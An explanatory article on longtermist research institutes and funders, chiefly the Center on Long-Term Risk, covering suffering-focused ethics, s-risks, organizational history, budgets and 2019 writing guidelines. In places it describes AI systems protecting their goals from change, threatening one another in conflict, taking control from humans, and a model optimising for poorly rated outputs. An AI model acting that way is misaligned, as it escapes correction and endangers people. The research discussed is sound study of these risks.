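# Organizations and funders working on priorities shared by suffering-focused and other longtermists

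## What do suffering-focused and other longtermists agree on?

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Many longtermists belong to effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. Longtermists disagree about what makes a future good. Some give preventing suffering priority over nearly everything else. Others also want a future full of happiness and achievement, and count its absence as an enormous loss. A few research institutes and funders, chiefly the Center on Long-Term Risk, Macroscopic Ventures, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Sentience Institute, work on problems that both groups want solved.

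### The terms

DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* splits longtermism into a moral claim and an empirical one. The moral claim is that future beings matter and will probably be the large majority of those our actions could affect. The empirical claim is that people alive now can predictably help them. Someone who funds AI safety research today because of its effect on people a thousand years from now accepts both claims. Critics doubt the empirical claim because the distant effects of any action may be impossible to foresee. The usual reply is that some conditions last for a very long time once they begin, so it is enough to foresee which of them a near-term event makes more likely. An AI system that outcompetes its rivals and then protects its own goals from change could bring about such a condition, which is why both suffering-focused and other longtermists give AI so much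 attention.

Suffering-focused ethics is the family of moral views that give preventing suffering priority over creating happiness. Someone with such a view would prevent one life of agony rather than create several blissful lives. Some of these views hold that added suffering can be outweighed, but only by a much larger amount of good, while the strictest forms of negative utilitarianism hold that no amount of good can outweigh it. Another position, the Asymmetry, holds that creating a miserable life is bad while creating a happy one is at best neutral.

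Symmetric views give happiness and equally intense suffering equal and opposite weight. Classical utilitarianism, the main example, holds that an hour of joy makes up for an hour of equally intense pain, and that adding a person whose life holds more joy than pain improves the world.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its standard definition in 2002. A pandemic that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe, and so would a world dictatorship that never fell.

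An s-risk is a risk of suffering on a cosmically significant scale. *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Althaus and Gloor, Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016) contrasts the term with Bostrom's "existential risk" and defines "significant" relative to the suffering one should expect in the future that people can still influence. One example would be an economy spread over many star systems that runs on digital workers who suffer and whose owners do not care. The closest precedent DiGiovanni offers is factory farming. People have killed at least 10 billion land animals a year for meat since 1970, and the number had reached about 70 billion a year by 2020. An s-risk need not be an existential risk. Althaus and Gloor imagine an event that creates 10<sup>25</sup> unhappy beings in a future that already holds 10<sup>35</sup> happy ones, which would reduce the future's potential by only a ten-billionth.

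### A worked example

The numbers below are invented and only illustrate where the two camps agree and disagree. Suppose the future can go one of three ways, and happiness and suffering can be measured in comparable units.

| Future | Happiness | Suffering | Value on a symmetric view | Value if only suffering counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing | 100 | 1 | +99 | −1 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
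| Conflict-ridden | 10 | 50 | −40 | −50 |

On the symmetric view, shifting one percentage point of probability from extinction to flourishing is worth 0.01 × 99, or +0.99. If only suffering counts, the shift is worth −0.01, because even the flourishing future contains some suffering and an empty one contains none. That loss is tiny, but a person who strictly holds the suffering-only view still has no reason of their own to fund the shift.

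By contrast, both views favor shifting one percentage point of probability from conflict to flourishing. The symmetric view values the shift at 0.01 × (99 + 40), or +1.39, and the suffering-only view at 0.01 × (50 − 1), or +0.49. This makes it a shared priority, an aim that is good on both suffering-focused and symmetric views. The two views would agree even if conflict were better than extinction on the symmetric view. If the conflict-ridden future held 60 units of happiness instead of 10, a symmetric longtermist would prefer it to extinction but would still value the shift at +0.89.

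Most people who care especially about suffering hold neither of these views. They value happiness but give suffering more weight, say ten times as much. At that weight, the shift from extinction to flourishing is worth +0.90 and the shift from conflict to flourishing +5.80. With these figures, preventing extinction stays worthwhile until the weight on suffering reaches 100, the ratio of happiness to suffering in the flourishing future. Althaus and Gloor state the general rule that reducing extinction risk is good by a person's values only if the expected ratio of future happiness to suffering exceeds the rate at which that person would trade one for the other.

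Under that rule, much depends on how good the future will be on present trends, which the example assumes. Someone who prevents extinction seldom gets to choose what follows. If survival leads to either flourishing or conflict, a longtermist who weighs happiness and suffering equally should want survival only if the chance of flourishing is above about 29 percent. If suffering gets ten times the weight, the threshold rises to about 84 percent. Althaus and Gloor report that some prominent effective altruists privately estimate the ratio of future happiness to suffering at a million to one. Althaus and Gloor also expect more happiness than suffering when the two are weighted equally, but they consider such an extreme ratio overconfident, given factory farming and how little anyone knows about what advanced technology will bring.

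Some longtermists compare preventing extinction to buying lottery tickets over all possible futures, including horrible ones. The Center for Reducing Suffering, a research group concerned with s-risks, uses the same comparison to argue that suffering-focused and other longtermists both have reason to reduce s-risks, since doing so raises the average value of the tickets whether or not one wants more of them.

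Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, points out that measures against one of these risks may increase another. Althaus and Gloor raise the case of disaster shelters, which might save humanity, but the survivors might rebuild with worse values and fiercer arms races than the world has now. Greater global stability, by contrast, plausibly improves both humanity's odds of survival and the quality of the future if it survives.

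The example also leaves out cost. If the same budget bought one and a half points of protection from extinction for every point of protection from conflict, a symmetric longtermist would do better to spend it on preventing extinction, even though conflict remains a shared priority. DiGiovanni concedes that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than extinction, which limits the expected gain from working on them. But he notes in their favour that few people work on them and that avoiding the worst cases may be easier than securing a very good future.

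DiGiovanni argues that people who are unsure which moral view is right may do best to choose actions that many plausible views endorse, and nearly all views condemn severe suffering but differ on what is positively good. The opposing argument is that this same uncertainty makes it prudent to prevent extinction and keep humanity's options open, because people can go on thinking about ethics if humanity survives. DiGiovanni answers that survival alone may not keep those options open, since settlers could spread too far apart to make common decisions, or AI systems could take control from humans. Althaus and Gloor grant the opposing argument some force and say that even people who care strongly about suffering should welcome some efforts to preserve humanity's options.

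### Why cooperate where aims differ

People who share a priority can work on it together while giving up little. Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, calls this a local alliance and gives the example of a utilitarian and a Hindu who both promote vegetarianism, for very different reasons. He is more interested in moral trade, which is made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. For example, Victoria cares about farm animals and Paul about global poverty. She agrees to give 1 percent of her income to fight poverty if he becomes a vegetarian. Neither would have done this without the agreement, and both think it makes the world better.

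Trade can work even between opponents. Ord imagines two colleagues about to give $1,000 each to rival campaigns for and against gun control. Their gifts would largely cancel out, so they send the $2,000 to Oxfam, which both admire. In DiGiovanni's longtermist version, people worried about suffering lobby governments against space exploration while others lobby for it, and both sides waste money they could have spent on something both consider better.

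Brian Tomasik, an essayist whose work the Center on Long-Term Risk publishes, illustrates the gain from compromise with a numerical example in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013). Deep ecologists want wild nature left as it is, while animal welfarists want to end the suffering in it. Each side has an even chance of taking control of the future and values total victory at 100, so continuing to fight has an expected value of 50 for each. If the welfarists instead remove 60 percent of suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals do not need, each side might value that guaranteed outcome at 60. Both sides gain because each can give up things that matter little to it and a lot to the other.

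Tomasik acknowledges that each side's share in such a bargain depends on its power, so a side with a small chance of winning can expect a small share. This would put suffering-focused longtermists at a disadvantage if, as seems likely, they are the smaller and poorer camp. Some agents will not want to bargain. For example, an agent who thinks a mind's value grows with the square of its size would prefer a 50% chance of getting all the matter in the universe to a guaranteed half of it.

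Such a bargain is hard to keep. Ord distinguishes trust that the other party is doing what it promised from trust that it would not have done so anyway. Receipts can show whether Victoria gave the money, but nobody can check whether Paul would have given up meat anyway. A funder and an institute that agree to respect each other's concerns face the same difficulty.

Tomasik's case for cooperation in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* (2014) relies on repeated dealings and reputation more than on contracts. He imagines two rival clubs at a university fair, each of which considers the other's message harmful. If both help with the general organizing, each ends up with a payoff of 10. If both work only on their own booths, each gets 7.5. In a single round, a club does better by working on its own booth, whatever the other does. But there will be another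 fair next year, and people remember who helped. Tomasik adds that cooperation strengthens a general norm, and that one's rivals may turn out to be right about ethics. He advises helping other value systems when it takes little sacrifice, and stopping if they keep taking without giving back. He considers secret cheating risky because a single discovery can ruin a reputation.

Applied to the long-term future, this means that people whose main concern is suffering should accept that others want to settle space. In exchange, those others should put more of their effort into making settlement humane and well governed, and less into making it more likely. In 2019 the Effective Altruism Foundation and Nick Beckstead, a longtermist philosopher, applied a related kind of mutual restraint in a pair of guidelines for writing about the long-term future.

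### Three aims that both sides can support

Since then the organizations have converged on a short list of aims. The EA Forum's reference entry *Macroscopic Ventures*, last edited in April 2026, lists the fund's aims as reducing existential risks from conflict, reducing catastrophic misuse of AI by malevolent or fanatical people, and improving the welfare of AI systems. "Existential" is a mainstream longtermist term, but the same list would work equally well as an agenda for reducing s-risks.

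Suffering-focused and other longtermists both worry about conflict between AI systems. Powerful systems with different goals might threaten one another and carry out the threats. DiGiovanni points out that they could create terrible outcomes as a tactic even if none of them wanted harm for its own sake, much as states can end up in wars that leave every party worse off. For suffering-focused longtermists, the danger is that a system might threaten to make large numbers of beings suffer. Other longtermists also worry about a war that could kill everyone or ruin what humanity might have built. Both groups are therefore interested in cooperative AI, which is research on making AI systems better at finding and keeping mutually beneficial arrangements with each other and with people, including research on how they bargain.

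AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their designers intend, is less obviously a shared priority. DiGiovanni thinks it would prevent some s-risks but doubts that it is reliably good on balance. An aligned system would also serve a sadistic master. An almost aligned system might be worse than an indifferent one, because it would treat suffering as important but act to increase it. In a harmless example of such a reversal, a bug at OpenAI made a language model maximize the outputs that people rated poorly. DiGiovanni thinks cooperative AI carries fewer such dangers, and far fewer people work on it.

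Keeping cruel or fanatical people out of power is perhaps the priority that most clearly appeals to both groups. Sadism, psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism tend to occur together, so people who enjoy causing pain may also be unusually drawn to power and good at getting it. The Center for Reducing Suffering warns that a future totalitarian regime, unlike past ones, might be global and stable. Led by a sadist, or by a zealot who wants to punish heretics, such a regime could inflict suffering indefinitely. It would also be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, because it would prevent humanity from becoming anything else.

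The case for moral consideration of sentient AI is less certain, because philosophers disagree about whether digital minds could feel anything. If they can, they may come to far outnumber biological creatures. DiGiovanni compares their possible position to slavery, where masters permitted great suffering because they gave the victims no moral weight. Symmetric longtermists share that fear but also see a potential benefit, since digital minds might take few resources to create and could be designed for happiness. The two sides can therefore agree that nobody should build machines that suffer and still disagree about whether to fill the galaxy with happy ones. DiGiovanni also doubts that it is always good to expand the moral circle, the set of beings whose interests people take into account.

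### The organizations and their names

Several of these organizations have changed names, which makes older documents confusing. Macroscopic Ventures began as the Center for Emerging Risk Research and took the name Polaris in July 2022, according to *Polaris Ventures*, an older version of its EA Forum entry. Idealist's nonprofit directory entry, *Macroscopic Ventures*, shows that the fund still makes grants outside the three aims, for instance to animal welfare. The Effective Altruism Foundation, a Swiss charity, ran the Center on Long-Term Risk until the end of 2021 and stopped operating in 2025. Open Philanthropy, a much larger longtermist funder, is now called Coefficient Giving.

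| Organization | Founded | Former names | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) | 2013 | Foundational Research Institute (until March 2020) | Research on worst-case risks from advanced AI, including conflict between AI systems |
| Sentience Institute | 2017 | None | Research on moral circle expansion and digital sentience |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 2019 | Center for Emerging Risk Research (until July 2022), then Polaris Ventures | Swiss nonprofit that makes grants and investments |
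| Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) | 2021 | None | Support for cooperative AI research, backed by a $15 million commitment from the Center for Emerging Risk Research |

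## How did the Center on Long-Term Risk move from moral advocacy to AI research?

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) grew out of a student group formed in Switzerland in 2011. Volunteers founded it in July 2013 as the Foundational Research Institute (FRI). According to CLR's *Transparency* (2026), the institute had no expenses in its first year and spent $28,422 in 2014. Brian Tomasik did much of the early thinking. FRI aimed to explore how suffering on an astronomical scale might come about and to make effective altruists aware of the possibility.

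FRI was one project among many at the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), which worked from Basel and later from Berlin. EAF's post *Plans for 2020*, from the end of 2019, describes the others. Raising for Effective Giving asked professional poker players for donations and in 2018 raised $5.16 million for charities, about 34 percent of it for longtermist ones. A ballot initiative that EAF launched in Zurich led the city to raise its development aid from $3 million to $8 million a year and to spend it according to evidence of effectiveness. Sentience Politics, a spin-off, gathered the 100,000 signatures required for a Swiss vote on a factory farming ban, which EAF thought had perhaps a 1 to 10 percent chance of passing. Another project, on the suffering of wild animals, became part of the Wild Animal Initiative in January 2019.

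Most of this work had little to do with the distant future. The Center on Long-Term Risk moved away from its other projects gradually, though a short history it wrote for donors in 2022 dated their end to 2019, while acknowledging that the account was simplified. In 2018, EAF handed its work of organizing effective altruists in German-speaking countries to others. It kept the poker fundraising at its existing size. It also ran a service that made donations tax-deductible for German, Swiss and Dutch donors, and at the end of 2019 it was still looking for someone to take this over. The service had passed on about $2.5 million to charities in 2018, but EAF estimated its benefit after costs at only $57,851.

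### Why EAF turned to research

EAF wrote that until 2018, longtermists who worried about extinction and those who worried about s-risks had worked together very little, although their philosophical views overlapped and both cared about AI. As a result, EAF's work on s-risks got less attention than it might have. EAF repeatedly asked other longtermists for feedback, and in response it decided to do less public moral advocacy and more research on how to reduce s-risks. It encouraged others concerned about s-risks to do the same.

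EAF added that it considered the research more pressing anyway, so it had two motives. It is hard to tell how much each one mattered, because an organization that wanted a larger and richer community to listen to it would have made the same choice as one that had changed its mind about what was most useful. But EAF called the decision a response to feedback, so the views of other longtermists had some influence.

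A commenter on the post pointed out that the change was a setback for anyone who wanted more people to adopt suffering-focused ethics, and suggested that two organizations might work better, one for s-risk research and one for promoting suffering-focused views. EAF answered that its workshops and early drafts had drawn a lot of engagement from effective altruists, unlike its previous writing on suffering-focused ethics. It also argued that effective altruists would find the ethics more convincing once s-risk research was better established, but it was less sure that this held outside the movement.

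EAF held three workshops in 2019. It called the ones in Berlin and near London "S-risk research workshop" and the one in the San Francisco Bay Area "Preventing disvalue from AI", a goal that people with almost any moral view could share. The Bay Area workshop, held in May, brought in 21 researchers on AI safety and strategy from OpenAI, DeepMind, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and elsewhere. They rated the content 4.3 out of 5 and estimated that attending was about four times as valuable as what they would otherwise have been doing. However, the hosts collected these ratings themselves, from people who had already chosen to spend two and a half days there. The attendance is better evidence that the new approach worked, since EAF had reported so little collaboration only a year earlier.

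Jesse Clifton, a doctoral student in statistics whom EAF hired part-time in 2019, wrote most of the research agenda *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*. It starts from the premise that s-risks might come from malevolence, accidents or conflict, and that conflict is among the most important and neglected of the three. The main fear was of threats against the things altruists care about, with the Cold War as a precedent. The agenda therefore covers how AI systems could make commitments that others believe, how they could bargain without destructive fights, and what can be learned from experiments with existing systems. EAF also listed research topics that it considered very important but that did not fit the agenda, including whether and how to advocate rights for sentient digital minds.

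The change was not easy for EAF. It published less in 2019 than it had planned, and it lacked a research leader with academic and management experience. It also admitted that it had not foreseen how much the new focus would change its employees' daily work.

### London and a new name

In late 2019 EAF moved its headquarters from Berlin to Primrose Hill in London to attract and keep staff more easily and to be near researchers in London and Oxford. The move was expensive because EAF lost its free office space and had to pay higher salaries to cover London's cost of living. Some supporters disagreed with the decision and thought EAF had made it carelessly, which EAF blamed on poor communication.

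On 6 March 2020 FRI became the Center on Long-Term Risk, and EAF kept its name only for its legal entities. In the announcement, the Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) called the FRI name confusing and grandiose for such a small group. British law also protects the word "institute", and the group did much besides academic research, such as making grants and advising people on careers. The EAF name no longer fitted either, and people in Britain could easily confuse it with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

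The team began with more than 600 ideas and wanted a name that would be respectable, "including in academia". CLR told its supporters that it had deliberately left out the word "suffering" because, in its experience, academics and others outside effective altruism associated the word with direct charity or with activism on present-day causes. The tagline and mission statement would mention suffering instead, and the word "risk" would hint at the focus on bad outcomes.

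In its first year under the new name, the Center on Long-Term Risk hired six people for its research team. It also ran its first summer research fellowship, a three-month program that received 67 applications, made 11 offers and led to at least four hires. The pandemic stopped workshops that year, so staff gave talks at OpenAI, Open Philanthropy and several other organizations. Jonas Vollmer, a co-founder who had led the organization, left in June. CLR also began a second research area, the danger from malevolent people in power.

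CLR became legally independent at the end of 2021, when its operations moved from EAF to a new British charity. Under its constitution, the charity's main purpose is to advance education about emerging technologies such as AI, including their potential benefits and risks (Center on Long-Term Risk, *Transparency*, 2021). The constitution also allows any other purpose that English law counts as charitable, and neither clause mentions suffering. EAF continued to collect donations for CLR for some time.

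### The case to donors

In *Plans for 2020*, the Effective Altruism Foundation set out who should give it money. Donors should want to improve the long-term future and should think EAF's strategy sound. That meant, for example, giving at least a 5 to 10 percent chance to transformative AI within 20 years. They should also accept at least one of the following:

- they give significant weight to some form of suffering-focused ethics;
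- they think s-risks are not unlikely compared with very good futures;
- they think work on s-risks is especially neglected and reasonably tractable.

Only one of these reasons depends on suffering-focused ethics. A classical utilitarian would qualify if they thought terrible futures were about as likely as wonderful ones, or if they thought terrible futures were much less likely but had so few people working on them that a donation would achieve a lot. EAF told people who disagreed with its conditions to give elsewhere.

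By the end of 2022, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) had broadened its appeal to donors and gave four reasons to support it. One was to reduce s-risks. CLR again explained that donors without suffering-focused views might also want to do this, for instance because they did not expect the future to be good enough to make survival the top priority. Another reason was its work on conflict between AI systems, a priority shared by suffering-focused and other longtermists. The other two were its research on acausal interactions and on general longtermist questions such as AI timelines and extraterrestrial civilizations.

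Acausal interactions occur between agents who cannot affect one another, perhaps because they live in distant parts of the universe. In theory, if such agents reason alike, one agent's decision to cooperate is evidence that the others will too. CLR studied a version of this idea called evidential cooperation in large worlds. One possible conclusion is that people should promote a weighted mixture of the values of agents across the universe. Someone who accepted this would have a reason to compromise with other value systems even if no one on Earth reciprocated.

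CLR published testimonials from people at other organizations. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left CLR for OpenAI, wrote that s-risk reduction and AI cooperation were high priorities "almost regardless of your values / ethical views". Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was glad someone was doing CLR's job, but he said he had seen it make only occasional, small progress, and he thought it spent effort on obvious dead ends.

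CLR also told donors that former summer fellows had moved on to longtermist organizations such as Redwood Research and Rethink Priorities. This benefits longtermists with a symmetric view whatever the fellows study, but donors concerned mainly with suffering would care whether the fellows keep working on problems related to s-risks.

CLR changed how it described its mission over the same years. An older donation page was titled *Support us to help reduce involuntary suffering*. The current one, *Donate*, describes only research on AI. The yearly posts on CLR's updates page show more continuity.

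| Year | How CLR or EAF described the mission |
|---|---|
| 2019 and 2020 | Building a global community of researchers and professionals "working on reducing risks of astronomical suffering" |
| 2021 | Addressing worst-case risks from advanced AI "in order to reduce the worst risks of astronomical suffering" |
| 2022 | Reducing the worst s-risks, in which many future beings are "locked into intense states of misery, suffering, and despair" |
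| 2023 and 2025 | Addressing worst-case risks from advanced AI "in order to reduce s-risks" |
| 2026 (donation page) | Funding "research on worst-case risks from advanced AI" |

From 2021, AI usually comes first in these texts, and suffering appears as the reason for working on it. The 2022 text is an exception, with the most graphic description of suffering in the series. The latest donation page is very brief, and a newcomer who sees only that page could give to CLR without learning that its founders' main concern was suffering. CLR still tells donors on its grant fund page that their money goes to reducing s-risks.

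### Budgets and donors

CLR's plans grew considerably after 2020. The figures below are not strictly comparable because they are in different currencies and the later ones are planned income, which may differ from spending.

| Year | Budget or planned income | Sought from donors |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $994,000 budget | $185,000, or $700,000 as a stretch goal |
| 2023 | £2.06 million income, £160,000 of it for grants | $750,000 to $3.18 million |
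| 2024 | £2.3 million income, or £3.0 million in the larger plan | $770,000 |
| 2026 | – | $400,000 |

The 2020 budget paid for the equivalent of 7.4 full-time employees. EAF had reserves for about 15 months and wanted enough for 18. Open Philanthropy had just awarded it $1 million over two years. The Center for Emerging Risk Research, now Macroscopic Ventures, promised in 2020 to contribute roughly its "fair share", but this did not cover all of CLR's costs, and the reserves fell that year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another longtermist funder, had given over $1.2 million by June 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Center on Long-Term Risk*. CLR's current list of institutional donors also includes Community Foundation Ireland.

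The growth stopped suddenly at the end of 2022. CLR cut its planned budget for 2023 by 30 percent, and employees took voluntary pay cuts so that the money would last six months. CLR attributed the shortfall only to "recent events". The most likely explanation is the collapse that November of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor to longtermist causes. CLR's minimum fundraising goal of $750,000 would have paid for three more months, in which it hoped to win a grant from a large institution.

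CLR soon planned to expand again. Its 2023 budget set aside about £718,000 for gross salaries. Its 2024 budget had about £1.0 million in the median version and nearly £1.4 million in the larger one. In that year's appeal, Clifton asked for $770,000 to reach the target.

In December 2025, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) asked for $400,000 to hire more people and keep 12 months of reserves. Its page *CLR Fundraiser 2025* (2025) at one point showed $20,012 raised. A later copy, with the campaign marked as completed, listed two gifts, one of $20,000 and one of €10, which account for nearly all of that sum. Large funders usually make grants directly, so the page doesn't show whether CLR reached its goal, but it suggests that CLR depends on a few large donors and gets little from small ones.

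### The CLR Fund

Some of CLR's donors give to a separate fund that makes grants to other people and groups. Three managers choose the grants by simple majority and may not fund CLR itself. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR Fund* lists 46 grants between September 2018 and March 2026. Of these, 25 paid for research, 12 for university study, five for career support and four for time off from teaching.

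The fund's first grant, $26,000 to Rethink Priorities, paid partly for a survey of effective altruists' views on population ethics. The managers thought that knowing one another's values would make moral cooperation easier. The first open application round, in 2019, led to six grants totaling $221,306. Another $600,000 remained unspent, partly because EAF had been unable to hire a grant analyst, and EAF advised donors interested in the fund to support EAF instead.

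The early grants still reflected EAF's interest in animals. In 2019 the managers gave $39,200 to the Wild Animal Initiative because they thought its research might increase concern for preventing suffering, although they did not believe it served their main priorities. In 2020 they gave $47,409 to Animal Ethics, an advocacy group, for work on wild animal suffering. They planned to check whether this kind of work was reliably valuable before funding more of it. No animal organization has received a grant since, but a few individuals have, including a doctoral student who studied moral attitudes to animals and digital minds.

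Research on bargaining and cooperation between AI systems received more money. The largest grant, $251,060 in 2021, went to the University of Michigan for work by the computer scientist Michael Wellman on designing and evaluating bargaining agents. The managers disagreed about the merit of this research but decided to take the risk. They also paid Samuel Martin about $78,000 to connect research on the safety of interacting AI systems with scenarios of existential catastrophe, a subject that matters to most longtermists.

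Three recipients, Johannes Treutlein, Tobias Pulver and Kaj Sotala, were former CLR employees. The managers acknowledged a potential conflict of interest in funding Treutlein's and Pulver's studies but were confident enough in both to go ahead. The fund also helped train future staff. Kokotajlo received time off from teaching in 2018 and joined CLR in 2020. DiGiovanni received $83,343 for his graduate studies and now leads a research team there. The managers also backed people, including Treutlein, who did not plan to make s-risks their main subject, in the hope that they would contribute occasionally.

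The fund has become much less active. It made ten grants in 2024, one in 2025 and two in the first three months of 2026, and the last three totaled only about $8,000. This may be partly because CLR lost several employees in 2024 and 2025 and cut back its work with the wider community.

### New leaders and a new agenda

Clifton resigned as executive director in January 2025 because he had come to believe that we are "clueless" about whether efforts to reduce s-risks lower or raise expected suffering (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2025). For six years he had thought this work was the most important thing in the world. But if nobody can say whether an intervention is more likely to do good or harm, high stakes give no reason to carry it out. The other researchers on the conceptual team, including DiGiovanni, had reached a similar view about cluelessness, while the rest of the staff and the board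 had not.

Clifton went to work part-time for Polaris Ventures (later renamed Macroscopic) to lead its animal welfare grants. He thought that work was more likely to be justified by his own values, though he was not certain it avoided the same problem. Tristan Cook became CLR's managing director and Mia Taylor its interim research director. They took the argument seriously but remained convinced that CLR should continue.

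Taylor left at the end of August for Forethought, another longtermist research organization. She had led CLR's research although she does not hold suffering-focused views. In *Summer Update 2025*, Taylor (2025) explained that she expected to do more good on other longtermist priorities, largely because her ethics differed from CLR's.

CLR reorganized its research in the same year. According to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), the empirical researchers now study how language models develop malicious "personas", or lasting patterns of behavior, during training. The traits they investigate include spitefulness, and the Cooperative AI Foundation helped pay for that work. The conceptual researchers work on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to the way parties bargain that leave none of them worse off than under their original approach. CLR wants to persuade AI companies to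 adopt policies that would make their systems more likely to use such improvements. Under a third agenda, "strategic readiness", CLR studies when it can intervene without making matters worse, which partly addresses the doubts that led Clifton to resign.

CLR planned to hire one to three empirical researchers, one conceptual researcher and a community coordinator in 2026. CLR's *Team* page lists nine employees, including several who appear to fill these posts, so CLR must have found at least some of the money for them. Cook still runs the organization, and DiGiovanni leads the work on safe Pareto improvements. Clifton and Taylor are trustees. CLR also took eight summer fellows in 2026, twice as many as the year before.

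## What did the 2019 grant and the two writing guidelines ask of each side?

In July 2019 Open Philanthropy gave the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) $1 million over two years. That spring and summer, EAF wrote guidelines on discussing the long-term future for authors with suffering-focused views, and Nick Beckstead wrote similar guidelines for the rest of the longtermist community. Beckstead worked for Open Philanthropy and was one of the grant's two investigators. This overlap makes it hard to tell whether the guidelines were a fair bargain between two moral outlooks or something the poorer side did to win support.

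### The grant

Spread evenly over two years, the grant would have covered about half of EAF's 2020 budget. Open Philanthropy wrote in its public notice, *Effective Altruism Foundation*, that the grant supported some of EAF's research and general operations, and was part of its own work on growing the effective altruism community. Open Philanthropy's staff shared EAF's wish to prevent suffering, but they believed that speculative, suffering-focused work could be counterproductive if communicated carelessly. They had therefore "felt ambivalent about EAF's work to date", although they liked some of its projects without reservation. EAF's staff reviewed the notice before it was published.

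Open Philanthropy said that a major purpose of the grant was to encourage EAF and other grantees in the field to put "greater emphasis on shared objectives between different value systems". The grant supported a change EAF had already begun, from moral advocacy to research on s-risks. Good Ventures, the foundation of Open Philanthropy's main funders, published the same amount and purpose in its own record of the grant but left out the ambivalence.

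### What EAF asked of suffering-focused writers

EAF's managers drafted their guidelines in March 2019, four months before the award, and revised them until at least September. Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019), in *EAF’s Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes*, start from a fear of violence. They consider people especially likely to do harm if they hold three beliefs at once:

- Negative future: on its present course, civilization's future will probably contain more disvalue than value.
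- Naive consequentialist unilateralism: one should always maximize expected value as one sees it, even against common sense and the views of nearly everyone else.
- Taking ideas seriously: one should take one's explicit beliefs literally and look for unconventional ways to act on them.

Someone who holds all three might decide to bring about human extinction, or to sabotage efforts to prevent it. EAF already argued against naive unilateralism, and it did not want to discourage people from taking ideas seriously, which it regarded as a core idea of effective altruism. So it decided to advocate the belief in a negative future less, and asked others to do the same.

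Suppose, using invented numbers, that an essay convinces 1,000 people that the future will be bad on balance, and that one in 200 of them already holds the other two beliefs. The essay has then produced five people who might do something terrible. If the writer drops the essay, those five never hold all three beliefs, but 995 harmless readers also miss an argument that may be sound. Whether dropping it is worthwhile depends on how likely each of the five is to act and how much damage one person could do. EAF estimated neither, and it knew of no specific case of such aggression.

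People with the strictest suffering-focused views need almost no evidence to believe that the future will be bad on balance, because they think any suffering makes it so. A writer can hardly defend such a view in public without also defending this belief, which EAF wanted to make less common. In a footnote, Vollmer and colleagues took no position on whether moral advocacy in general is uncooperative, but anyone who followed their advice closely would do less of it.

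EAF gave both moral and self-interested reasons for restraint. Extinction would be a disaster by other people's values, and common-sense morality forbids violence. An attempt to cause extinction would very likely fail or backfire, which would plausibly increase suffering. Mistrust could also shut suffering-focused people out of the best networks and out of work on AI alignment. In return for restraint, Vollmer and colleagues expected regular retreats with leading alignment researchers, advice from senior people, and better access to talent and large donors. They thought many of their recommendations were worth following even if nobody reciprocated.

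The first of their four recommendations was to minimize the chance that readers would contemplate causing extinction. Authors should ask whether anyone could conclude that causing extinction was a good idea, including people who heard a garbled version second-hand. A text is riskiest if it praises efforts to raise extinction risk, draws attention to destroying the world as an option or suggests methods. If such ideas were central to a text, EAF asked the author to reconsider publishing it. More broadly, it recommended writing about practical ways to reduce s-risks "without mentioning how the future could be bad overall", saying that plenty of theoretical articles already existed. Authors could still share drafts privately with other researchers, as EAF had done.

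Those who wrote about fundamental questions anyway should be balanced, beyond what academic norms require. That meant including some of the best arguments against their own position and, where appropriate, mentioning how widely effective altruists accept those arguments. Vollmer and colleagues suggested works to cite:

- On ethics, they listed Beckstead's doctoral dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, along with pieces by the philosopher Theron Pummer and the researcher Carl Shulman.
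- On moral uncertainty, they listed Nick Bostrom, William MacAskill, and a paper by Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord.
- On whether the future will in fact go well, they listed optimistic essays by Paul Christiano and Ben West, and one by Shulman on whether pleasure and pain are equally energy-efficient.

They added that most researchers who focus on reducing suffering expect the long-term future to be very positive on empirical grounds, and that the best case for working on s-risks therefore rests on fairly strong moral assumptions or on how few people do it. This makes the advice on moral arguments especially restrictive, because an author who leaves out the strong assumptions has to rely on neglectedness. For writing about present-day suffering, EAF suggested appealing to quality of life, or to the fact that everyone agrees suffering is bad, instead of mentioning suffering-focused views.

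Under the heading of cooperation and compromise, EAF encouraged authors to mention moral trade and to acknowledge that people can also improve the long-term future by preventing extinction and helping humanity flourish. Its reading list included Bostrom's paper on the unilateralist's curse, which arises when many well-meaning people can each take a risky step alone. Even if most of them judge correctly that the step would do harm, the one who most overestimates its benefits will go ahead.

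In its last recommendation, EAF asked authors to include graphic descriptions of suffering and dystopian futures only where they were integral to the point, and to add caveats. It thought these descriptions could provoke rash decisions and make particular bad outcomes seem more likely than they are.

EAF meant its guidelines for anyone who wrote or spoke in public, on blogs and social media as well as in scholarly journals. It used a checklist to tell authors to imagine their "least sophisticated reader" and to ask people with different views for feedback. But Vollmer and colleagues did not ask anyone to lie or distort their views, and they said honesty should take priority where an author could not reconcile it with cooperation. This rule helps an author who would otherwise have to write something false more than one who has been advised to avoid a subject, since silence about a belief is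 rarely a lie.

### What Beckstead asked of other longtermists

Beckstead wrote *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks* in response to EAF's guidelines. In the version dated 3 July 2019, he asked authors to go out of their way to highlight points that matter to people with suffering-focused views, even points the authors themselves consider secondary (Beckstead, 2019). He also asked them to acknowledge that even if humanity survives, the future could turn out far worse than it might have been, perhaps with a great deal of suffering. He suggested this could happen if flawed cultures left a lasting mark, AI alignment failed in certain ways, advanced AI systems came into conflict, or a single world power governed by poor principles.

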